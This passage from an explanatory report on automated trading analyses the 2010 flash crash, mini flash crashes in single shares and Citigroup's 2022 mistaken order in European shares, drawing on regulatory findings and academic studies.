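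HFTs in the share market behaved much the same way, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by the SEC official Gregg Berman. Seventeen HFT firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, about their normal share. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, they went from roughly neutral to net selling with marketable orders. Berman rejected the claims that HFTs directly caused the crash and that they steadied the market, and said they "did ride that wave down".

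### Was the order big enough?

CME Group (2010) defended the order the day after the regulators published their findings. It pointed out that Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 9% of trading while its algorithm was running, and for less than 5% of sales in the 3½ minutes before the low. The firm did more than half of its selling while the price was rising. CME Group earns money from E-mini trading, so it had an interest in clearing its market of blame, but its figures are broadly consistent with the regulators'.

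The low percentages are misleading because most of the volume came from traders passing contracts to one another, so net sales by longer-term investors are a better comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's 35,000 contracts were more than 40% of the selling. Without them, fundamental buyers would have bought a few thousand more contracts than fundamental sellers sold, if everyone else had behaved the same way. Some of the buyers probably came in only because the price was falling, so this calculation may exaggerate the importance of the order.

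CME Group's point about timing is harder to answer, because the algorithm sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the low and about 7,000 a minute during the recovery. If fast selling alone had caused the crash, the price should have kept falling after 2:45.

Berman replied that the order affected the price indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread through the market. His explanation is plausible, because the HFTs bought first and sold later. It is also hard to disprove, since an effect with no fixed delay could fit almost any sequence of prices.

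The shrinking supply of bids is a better explanation. According to Berman, the E-mini order book contained bids for about 100,000 contracts in the morning, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 by the time the price reached its low. Selling 2,700 contracts a minute while bids are disappearing can push the price down further than selling 7,000 a minute once buyers have returned.

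Few traders would have noticed at first that bids further below the current price were disappearing. Bids within about a tenth of a percent of the price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer stayed narrow. A program that checked only these two things would have detected no problem.

The square-root law also suggests that size alone can't explain the crash. In the three days before it, an average of 2.4 million contracts traded each day, and the price typically moved about 1.5% between its high and low. With the constant set at one, the law predicts that a 75,000-contract order would move the price by roughly 0.3%. The actual fall was almost 20 times as large. The law describes averages and doesn't account for selling several hours' worth of contracts in 20 minutes, but this gap supports the regulators' view that the order was dangerous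 because of how and when Waddell & Reed sold.

### When futures and shares came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The flash crash* that the fall became so severe because arbitrage broke down. Suppose a fund wants to sell 1,000 contracts in Chicago, where buyers want only 300, while investors in New York want to buy SPY shares worth another 700 contracts. Arbitrageurs normally buy the remaining 700 contracts from the fund and sell SPY to the investors. If the arbitrageurs stop, the fund has to cut its price until buyers in Chicago take those 700 contracts.

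Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, a summary of the research, that prices on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed. This happened in the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 hardest-hit shares of the index. For instance, 3M shares had a noticeably different price on the BATS exchange from elsewhere just before they plunged. INSEAD Knowledge, from the business school where Yueshen works, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

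The breakdown can't have started the crash, because Menkveld and Yueshen date it to about 2:44:27, more than three minutes after the E-mini began its steep fall. Its timing fits the last minute of the fall much better, when the price dropped fastest and the bids ran out. But falling prices may also have caused the breakdown, because fast price changes make it riskier to trade in two markets at once. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive.

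Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined this breakdown using order books recorded to the millisecond. They measured how quickly traders changed their SPY orders on Nasdaq, in New Jersey, after a price change in Chicago. Traders usually took 7 to 8 milliseconds to respond, and this continued until the five-second pause. Programs in New Jersey were therefore still receiving and adjusting to Chicago's prices when the arbitrage failed, so a communications failure is an unlikely cause.

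After the pause, the response disappeared until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes from 2:46:30, SPY traded the equivalent of at least five index points above the futures. An arbitrageur could have bought the futures and sold SPY to make about $250 per contract, 20 times the value of a one-tick move.

Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs could not take on larger positions. On a normal day, the price moves up and down, so an arbitrageur who has bought futures and sold SPY soon gets a chance to reverse both trades. On 6 May the price moved in one direction for several minutes, so the positions kept growing, and the firms that guarantee traders' deals limit how large such positions can get. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why so few arbitrageurs made an unusually profitable trade.

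### Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders, with the intention of canceling them. A large number of offers can make it look as though many people want to sell, so other traders may lower their prices.

According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically placed offers to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices, 2,400 in total. These were the fourth to seventh best selling prices, far enough from the market that nobody was likely to accept the offers. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't settle whether his orders helped cause the crash.

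Aldrich and colleagues tested this on 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. They compared the balance of offers and bids at each level of the order book with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at the fourth to seventh levels was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points. After about two minutes, the effect was still only around 0.02 basis points. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash, a fall that would have taken about 25,000 such additions to produce.

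Without 6 May in the sample, even this tiny five-second effect at those levels was no longer statistically significant. Offers greatly outnumbered bids in the half hour before the crash, but the same was true on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed.

An average over 34 days may not describe what happens when the order book is nearly empty. Aldrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out that a program watched the deeper levels and withdrew its bids because of Sarao's offers. Terry Hendershott, an expert for the government, also found that large imbalances between offers and bids affected later prices. Still, Sarao's offers seem to have had at most a small effect on a market that was already short of buyers.

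After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That fits poorly with the regulators' findings, which identified the sale of E-mini contracts as the trigger. Berman had also said that bids dried up in the E-mini before they did in shares.

### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

The pause came from Stop Logic, a CME Group safeguard against stop orders setting each other off. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. Suppose the E-mini is at 1,060 and traders have stop orders at 1,059, 1,058 and so on. If there are few bids, the first stop order pushes the price down far enough to set off the second, which sets off the third.

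The exchange's software checks whether a chain of this kind would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. If so, it halts trading before the chain can run. During the halt, traders can send, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades. The exchange then finds a new starting price with an auction, as it does every morning.

A person can barely read a screen and send an order in five seconds, so programs probably placed most of the orders that arrived during the halt. The halt gave buyers a chance to enter bids before the next sale went through. It also briefly removed the advantage of being first, much as a batch auction does.

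The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, and the regulators treated it as a success. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because futures and SPY prices remained out of line with each other for several minutes afterwards. They also found that reports of off-exchange SPY trades had been reaching the public feed with growing delays since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started soon after. Traders may have stayed away until they could tell which prices were out of date.

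Berman's interviews count against this idea. Some firms had noticed delays on the public feed, but most of those supplying bids and offers used the exchanges' direct feeds and said that the delays weren't really a problem. With only one such crash to study, nobody can be sure whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

### People had time, but it didn't always help

The most important human decision, how to execute the order, came before selling began. Within the previous year, Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least as large using some manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

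A simple price limit, such as an instruction to stop after a 2% fall, would have halted the company's algorithm before the final and steepest part of the crash. The crash might still have happened, because other longer-term investors sold about 45,000 contracts net over the same 13 minutes.

People could also have stepped in while the algorithm was running. Nine minutes passed before the steep fall began, and another four before the low. That is far longer than anyone has in a race between exchanges, and long enough for a trader to notice a falling price and cancel an order. But the trader would have had to see the danger in time, because cancelling in the last 15 seconds would have achieved little.

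In the share market, people took over from programs, and the result was worse. When prices moved too far, many firms' systems stopped, as designed, so that staff could check whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data. Staff also worried about their losses, whether exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard of yet.

Many firms decided to stay out of the market. Others traded by hand, but could follow only a few stocks while volume was rising nearly tenfold. Each firm had a sensible reason to wait, but together they left some stocks with almost no buyers.

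Procter & Gamble's shares, for example, were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 of them changed hands. Berman asked why nobody in the market could find $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. The price rose by more than a quarter over the next five minutes, so a buyer would have made a large profit.

The one-cent trades came from stub quotes, which are bids at absurdly low prices that nobody is expected to accept. Some market makers posted them to meet a duty to keep bidding at all times. When the higher bids disappeared, ordinary investors' orders to sell at the best available price traded against the stub quotes. Many of those orders were stop orders, set up to limit losses.

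After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled all trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. Traders complained that they couldn't have known the cutoff in advance, and this uncertainty had been one of their reasons for not buying.

Working out what had happened took much longer than the crash itself had lasted. The CFTC collected the E-mini data in a few weeks, but the SEC needed three months to assemble the share data because each exchange kept its records differently. Regulators later introduced trading halts for single shares and a common system of records.

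### Front-running is a poor description

Nobody has shown that a broker or trader misused confidential knowledge of Waddell & Reed's order, and CME Group says that other traders didn't know its size. The HFTs also began by buying from the company, whereas a front-runner would have sold first.

When the HFTs later sold, they were trading in the same direction as a large order, as back-runners do. But they sold only about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated. The Chicago group as a whole was getting rid of contracts it didn't want, whereas the Swedish HFTs went on to build positions on the same side as the institutions. The published figures cover only the group, so some of its 16 accounts may have built short positions.

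### A price spike without a large order

On 15 October 2014, the price of US Treasury bonds rose sharply and fell back between about 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., although no major news came out. Kirilenko and colleagues say this revived the debate about whether automated markets are vulnerable to sudden disruption. Five US agencies investigated and, in their 2015 report, identified no single cause and no single order like Waddell & Reed's.

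If the agencies were right, a sudden price movement of this kind doesn't require one large order. The theory that Kirilenko and colleagues use to explain 2010, a model by Huang and Wang, doesn't require one either. In the model, staying in the market all day is expensive, so market makers commit too little money to absorb a rare surge of selling, and the price has to fall sharply before they will buy more. Fifty funds selling 1,500 contracts each could use up the market makers' capacity as easily as one fund selling 75,000. Even in 2010, more than half of the net selling by longer-term investors came from sellers other than Waddell & Reed.

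The comparison is limited because the Treasury price went up before it came down, and because bonds trade on several platforms, so an investor could have spread a large order across them in a way that was hard to trace. The Treasury event also can't show that Waddell & Reed's order was unimportant in 2010. A market that can jump without a large order may still be much more likely to jump when somebody sends one with no price limit.

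## Single shares: crashes that begin and end within seconds

Single shares jump in price far more often than whole markets do. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and went straight back to their earlier price. Researchers call such events mini flash crashes, although about half of them are upward spikes. In 2017, about a dozen a day still occurred in US shares, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

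### What counts as a mini flash crash

The usual definition of such a crash comes from the market-data company Nanex. A share's price must fall at least ten times without rising in between, and by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike is the same pattern with the price rising instead of falling.

This definition doesn't require the price to recover, and the price often doesn't. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, followed the 100 trades after each event in 2007 and 2008. About 25% of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30% never recovered even a fifth of the movement.

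Small changes to the time limit have little effect on the count. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found 526 events in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 with a limit of 1.5 seconds, and 585 with a limit of two seconds.

The number of crashes a study finds depends heavily on the conditions it sets besides the size of the price movement. In *How do participants behave during Flash events*, written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) looked for price movements of at least 1% that were unusually large for the share. The movements also had to come with heavy trading, affect at least two trading venues and reverse by at least half within 30 minutes. The researchers excluded events involving news or a trading halt. Only 40 events in the 350 largest UK shares met these conditions in 18 months.

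Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, instead counted the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second intervals for each share as events. A US trading day has 2,340 such intervals, so this method finds about two events per share per day on average, however calm the market is.

### A market of machines

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known study of these events. It found 18,520 of them between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day, and treats them as evidence that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to react to. A journal published the research in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

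Short events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. This pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this threshold, the market changes from a mix of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

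Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader chooses between strategies that respond to the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. They assume that very fast programs have to be simple, which means m is small, so there are few strategies and many programs end up using the same one.

In a model with 1,000 traders who look back at 12 price movements, the traders have 8,192 strategies to choose from and rarely use the same one. The typical price fluctuation is about 30 in the model's units. If they look back at only three, they have 16 strategies, with about 63 traders for each, and the typical fluctuation is between 144 and 204. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called a group of programs using the same strategy a "cyber mob".

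The model shows that crowding could cause mini flash crashes, but the price data don't identify the traders, so they can't confirm that crowding caused the observed crashes. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that testing them might require data on who traded.

The comparison with human reaction times is also weaker than it looks, because people can cause price changes that are too fast for them to respond to within 650 milliseconds. The exchange's matching engine can fill one person's order against dozens of waiting orders in a few milliseconds. If single orders cause many of the short events, while the longer ones need several traders, the sizes of short and long events could follow different patterns without any cyber mob.

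Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the ten shares with the most events were all those of financial institutions. They compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks, and the 2008 financial crisis to the break. Braun and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, based on gaps in the order book. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008, compared with nine for Apple. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels while Apple's was densely filled, so the same order would move Goldman's price further.

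### One order sweeps the book

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, by Golub, Keane and Poon, attributes these crashes to US trading rules. The order protection rule, the routing rule that the SEC has proposed scrapping, protects only the best bid and offer on each exchange, not those further down the order book.

A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order. The trader sends each exchange that displays a better price an order large enough to take all the shares displayed there, and sends the rest to a single exchange. That exchange can then fill its part immediately, without checking prices elsewhere.

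In an invented example, a trader wants to sell 2,700 shares on exchanges A and B and will accept any price down to $49.40.

| Exchange | Bids before the sweep | Shares sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 shares at $50.00 and 200 more at every five cents below | 2,400 | From $50.00 down to $49.45 |
| B | 300 shares at $50.00 and 5,000 at $49.98 | 300 | $50.00 |

The price on A falls 11 times in a row, by 1.1% in total, which meets Nanex's definition even though only one trader has sold anything. Buyers on B are still bidding $49.98 for 5,000 shares, so the next trade may take place there, and the price would then seem to have recovered at once.

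The trader would have received $616 more by selling 2,200 of A's shares on B instead. But the Canadian records suggest that B's bids might have disappeared before another order could get there, and some traders may prefer a certain sale at a bad price.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and from May 2010. They counted an event as a sweep if all its trades were marked as sweep orders, ignoring any opening trades within the best available prices. About 68% of the events qualified. In another 5%, an exchange had forwarded part of an ordinary order to rivals with better prices and then filled the rest from its own book. The remaining 27.5% fitted neither description.

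The average event involved 19 trades and about 14,000 shares. The Goldman Sachs fall was larger, with 58 trades totaling 86,000 shares worth about $10 million. All but the first trade carried the sweep mark.

This theory also weakens an argument that Johnson and colleagues made against blaming regulation. They reasoned that because spikes were about as common as crashes, a rule that applies only to falling prices couldn't be responsible. However, the order protection rule leaves deeper offers as exposed as deeper bids, so sweeps should cause both spikes and crashes.

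The sweep mark doesn't identify the sender, though. If five firms each reacted to a falling price with a sweep order, the public data could look much the same as if one firm had sent everything. Golub and colleagues suspect HFTs because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders directly. But brokers can send them for clients such as pension funds.

### A large order or a thin order book?

Braun and colleagues looked for single orders in another way, by finding the biggest single jump in the best bid or offer during each of 5,529 events in 478 large US shares. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, this jump moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, it met the 0.8% threshold by itself. Braun and colleagues attribute these jumps to single market orders, which people as well as programs can send, and conclude that their results don't support the theory of Johnson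 and colleagues.

These orders are called large because they moved the price a lot, regardless of how many shares were involved. An order for 500 shares is large in this sense if the order book is nearly empty. The data were accurate only to the second. The best bid can also drop suddenly because the trader who placed it cancelled it.

Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with more precise data from 2014 and 2021. They added up the shares traded before each event reached the 0.8% threshold. Larger price jumps tended to follow lighter trading, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if unusually large orders were the main cause. The average gap between the best bid and the best offer also widened before the events began. Most events occurred soon after the market's opening at 9:30 a.m. or its close at 4 p.m., when order books are often thin.

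Some researchers conclude that mini flash crashes mainly happen when traders have cancelled enough orders to leave gaps in the order book and a market order then trades across one. They therefore think reactions between programs are an unlikely cause. Their data can't establish this, because the data covered only the best bid and offer, and the researchers had to infer the cancellations. Programs may also have cancelled in reaction to something, as market makers did in Canada when a trade took place on another exchange, so automated reactions could themselves have thinned the order book.

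None of these studies establishes how often a large institutional order triggers a crash. The 68% for sweeps refers to a type of order, and the 57% to 60% for single jumps refers to an effect on the price. Small orders in thin books could produce both figures, and neither figure links an event to a parent order. The evidence that thin books contribute is good, but Henrichs and colleagues don't estimate what percentage of events thin books explain.

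Mini flash crashes had not become rarer by 2021. With a two-second limit, the shares in Braun and colleagues' sample averaged about six events a year in 2007 and 2008. The shares in Henrichs and colleagues' sample averaged about six in 2014 and about 16 in 2021. The 2021 average falls to about 11 without the 444 events in American Airlines shares on 28 January. Henrichs and colleagues attribute that month's surge to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on falling prices rush to buy. The comparison is rough because the samples contain different shares and the later counts include trading outside normal hours.

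### Do fast traders cushion the fall?

Even if HFTs don't start these events, they can make them milder or worse. Brogaard and colleagues studied 26 independent HFT firms on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. On average, the firms bought when prices were plunging and sold when prices were soaring, even in the largest movements. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017), which includes the accepted version of the study, adds that the firms seemed to earn more on days with extreme movements, so they had a reason to stay in the market.

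When several shares moved sharply at once, the same firms took more shares from the order book than they supplied. Sokolov suggests that they had built up large positions across many shares and reached their own risk limits. HFTs may therefore help when one share falls but not when the whole market falls, as it did on 6 May 2010.

The UK study is less favourable to HFTs, which at first traded against the price movement and then began to follow it. In events shorter than a second, they cancelled their best-priced orders and didn't replace them until the pressure had eased. In longer events, they placed new orders further from the current price.

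But investment banks, which the study calls "hybrid" firms, did most of the trading that pushed prices. Neither this study nor the earlier London study could separate the banks' own fast trading from their trading for clients.

| | Share of trading during events | Average profit per event on completed trades | Average gain or loss on positions still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs | 21% | £2,200 | –£2,613 |
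| Hybrid firms | 74% | –£633 | –£1,587 |
| Slower firms | 5% | £1,177 | £1,491 |

The study found that HFTs profited on their completed trades. Including their remaining positions, they lost about £400 per event on average, and the slower firms did best. A single event caused the HFTs' loss on those positions, and without it they would have gained £606. With only 40 events, neither result is very reliable. The sums are also small, so these profits give HFTs little reason to cause crashes deliberately.

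The UK study provides little evidence about sweeps of a single exchange because it excluded events confined to one venue. The FCA presents it as a study of why an initial trigger leads to an extreme movement, not of what causes the trigger. Thirty of the 40 events also took longer than a second to reach their highest or lowest price, and some took several minutes.

*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) studied 148 crashes in 37 large French shares in 2013. Fast trading by investment banks and their clients started most of them, and market makers made them worse, especially when several shares fell together. Slower traders did much of the buying. Brogaard and colleagues' HFT group included only independent firms, so some of the selling those firms absorbed may have come from banks with their own fast programs.

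The length of the measurement period can also change whether an HFT appears to have worsened or cushioned a crash. Suppose an HFT sells 1,000 shares during a half-second crash, then buys 3,000 over the next nine seconds while the price is still low. Over ten seconds, it bought a net 2,000 shares and seems to have cushioned the fall, even though it was selling during the crash.

Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, therefore timed each event from its own sequence of price changes instead of using fixed intervals. They found no evidence that HFTs triggered the events, but found that HFTs added to the imbalance between buying and selling while prices were moving. An earlier version, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (2019), covered 74 Nasdaq shares and called HFTs' behaviour in 1.5-second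 crashes "ambiguous". The 2025 result is more convincing for events this short, but Brogaard and colleagues may still be right about full ten-second intervals.

### Setting limits before the order goes out

A sweep needs only one impatient trader and a thin order book, so "front-running" describes it poorly. The term also doesn't fit the HFTs in the UK study, which first traded against the price movement. Their later trades with the movement are closer to back-running, but they may have been following the price without having detected any large order.

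Nobody can intervene in a crash that lasts 400 milliseconds, so the sender's price limit is the most useful human control. In the invented sweep, a limit of $49.90 instead of $49.40 would have stopped the sales on A after 600 shares and a fall of 0.2%. Golub and colleagues point out that traders choose this limit themselves and should know what a loose one can do. They want regulators to act against traders who cause crashes with sweep orders and to consider banning the orders.

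Extending the order protection rule to every price in the book would also prevent sweeps like the one in the example, but Golub and colleagues think it would be expensive and confusing. Exchanges would have to send orders to bids that might be gone by the time the orders arrived. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding programs that trade against the most popular strategies, but someone would have to know what those strategies are.

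Exchanges can also pay market makers to stay in the market, or they can limit how far prices may move, as US price bands have done since 2013. The Paris exchange did both in 2013. Its market makers received rebates for supplying shares but still made crashes worse, and none of the 148 crashes triggered the exchange's price limits.

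## 2 May 2022: Citigroup's mistaken order in European shares

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion of them. The bank's software blocked more than half of the order and sent most of the rest to an execution algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by 8% and then recovered.

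Citigroup had set many limits in advance, and two UK regulators later investigated why those limits hadn't been enough. The details of that morning come mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.

### The wrong box

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. Buying them would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so its trader set out to sell some of the shares in the index, starting with $58 million from continental Europe. The spreadsheet tool that could have built this basket of shares wasn't working. At 08:54 London time, the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

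PTE had one box for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software had used a price of –1 per unit, and the field showed –58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

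At 08:56, a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which stop an order whatever the trader does, and the rest were for soft blocks, which the trader could override. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the whole list filled 40 screens. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

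Only one soft block concerned the total value of the basket, called the "wave notional". Its warning was at the bottom of the list and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

A final box then asked the trader to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion. This figure was correct, and the trader clicked OK.

Both regulators criticised the pop-up's design, but a better one might not have been enough, since the trader also accepted the final box, which was short and accurate. Habit is a likely explanation, because people who regularly see warnings about harmless orders learn to click through them. According to the PRA, after a smaller mistake on the same kind of desk in November 2020, a trader said that one of these pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

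### What the software stopped

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects others, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
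| Orders that no control suspends | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The sum of the last two values is $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion above them. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion, so the $24.6 billion may be what remained unsold.

PTE's hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but let through an order for $1.9 billion of one company's shares. In an index weighted by company size, such a limit tends to stop the orders for the largest companies and pass those for smaller ones, whose shares are harder to sell in bulk.

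Two further hard blocks would each have stopped the whole basket, according to the FCA. The first was a limit on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since May 2013 but the bank had never introduced in London. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the mistake. The second was a block on any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The bank applied it to orders sent straight to exchanges, but not to those sent through its algorithms.

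The algorithm was a common type that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). It splits an order in proportion to the share's usual trading volume at each time of day. Suppose a million shares of a company usually trade between now and the close, 20,000 of them in the next ten minutes. Given an order to sell 10,000 shares, the algorithm sells 200 in those ten minutes, which hardly anyone notices. Given a mistaken order for five million, it tries to sell 100,000, five times the usual total for those ten minutes.

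Splitting an order limits but doesn't prevent the damage from a mistake. In 14 minutes, Citigroup's algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, but this was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

A limit on how quickly the algorithm could send messages caused most of the suspensions. Another control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived, but it suspended only eight. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

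### The crash ended before the order did

The algorithm started at 08:56:40. The STOXX 600, a Europe-wide share index, fell by more than two percentage points in about two minutes from 08:58, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Within five minutes of the algorithm's start, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

The Nordic markets fell furthest. Prices dropped about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, according to a disciplinary decision by the Helsinki exchange, reprinted in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Fortune (2022) reported falls of more than 5% in Belgium and about 3% in France and the Netherlands.

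Nordic prices returned to roughly their earlier level after about seven minutes, at around 09:05, before anyone at Citigroup knew that the bank was responsible for the fall. The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

The algorithm seems to have kept selling after prices recovered. At 09:07, the bank's risk system showed a net short position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly. If this consisted mainly of the mistaken sales, the algorithm sold about $600 million of the $1.4 billion in the last three and a half minutes. This is a rough estimate, because the regulators don't break the position down. Selling during the recovery would resemble the crash of 2010, when Waddell & Reed's algorithm did the same.

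Buyers were scarce that morning because of a public holiday in the UK. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that European markets had about a quarter less liquidity than normal, so shares were harder to trade without moving the price.

### How other firms' programs reacted

The FCA and the PRA were investigating Citigroup's controls, and their notices do not cover how other firms' programs behaved during the crash. They wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the fall in prices, but the Nasdaq group, which runs the exchanges in Stockholm, Helsinki and Copenhagen, found that Citigroup was the largest seller and had triggered the fall. Citigroup accepted responsibility.

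John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the real problem was "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". He also blamed funds that use computers to follow price trends. His explanation is plausible, but he gave it the day after the crash and offered no data.

Turnover figures published by the exchange show that shares worth €378 million changed hands on Nasdaq's Nordic markets in the eight minutes from 08:57, about five times the average. Some of the extra €300 million or so was Citigroup's own selling, and the rest must have come from other traders. Nobody can say whether other programs worsened or cushioned the fall without knowing how much of the selling was Citigroup's and who else was selling. An analysis of individual accounts, like the one Kirilenko and colleagues made of the 2010 crash, could show which happened.

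Other firms could see only the child orders, not the $444 billion or even the $189 billion. Nobody has produced evidence of back-running. There is even less reason to suspect front-running, since the trader didn't know the order's true size and so couldn't have leaked it.

### The people who were supposed to notice

Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk monitored orders from the bank's own traders. One of its jobs had been vacant for a year, and its staff were on leave on 2 May. At 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order went out, it handed over its monitoring to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders.

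Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the covering desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The screen showed that all the orders came from one trader. The desk didn't pass the alerts on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks, searched the news for a cause and answered questions from clients. They learned that their own bank had caused the fall only after the trader had cancelled the order.

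A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, more than 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, so the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and about three and a half minutes.

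Better monitoring would have reduced the bank's sales but probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. If somebody had understood the alerts the moment they appeared and taken as long as the trader did to cancel, the selling would have stopped at about 09:00:15. By then, European shares had been falling sharply for two minutes.

Nasdaq also had trouble finding anyone to ask. The person registered as Citigroup's head of trading no longer held the job, and the exchange had to call several people before it got an explanation at 10:09 London time. Citigroup asked it to cancel trades at 13:08. Bloomberg had reported that the exchange saw no reason to do so. Citigroup lost $48 million.

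### Four years of warnings

The PRA fined Citigroup for failings that went back to April 2018, because the bank had already had several chances to fix its controls.

In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it up and bought two million shares with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

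In May 2021, a Citigroup algorithm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in total. The bank had switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug had switched off several more, including the one that catches repeated orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff didn't notice the problem because the disabled checks sent no alerts. The exchange discovered it, and the bank took another 18 minutes to stop the orders.

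In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors warned that nobody in the region was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks in PTE, and that mistaken orders could disrupt the market as a result. The PRA wrote to banks the same month about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. By May 2022, Citigroup had fixed many of the problems that its auditors and the PRA had raised, but the London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket.

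The bank also tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. A test of the whole chain could have exposed gaps between systems, such as the missing daily-volume limit on orders that passed from PTE to an algorithm.

### Rules for controls before an order reaches the exchange

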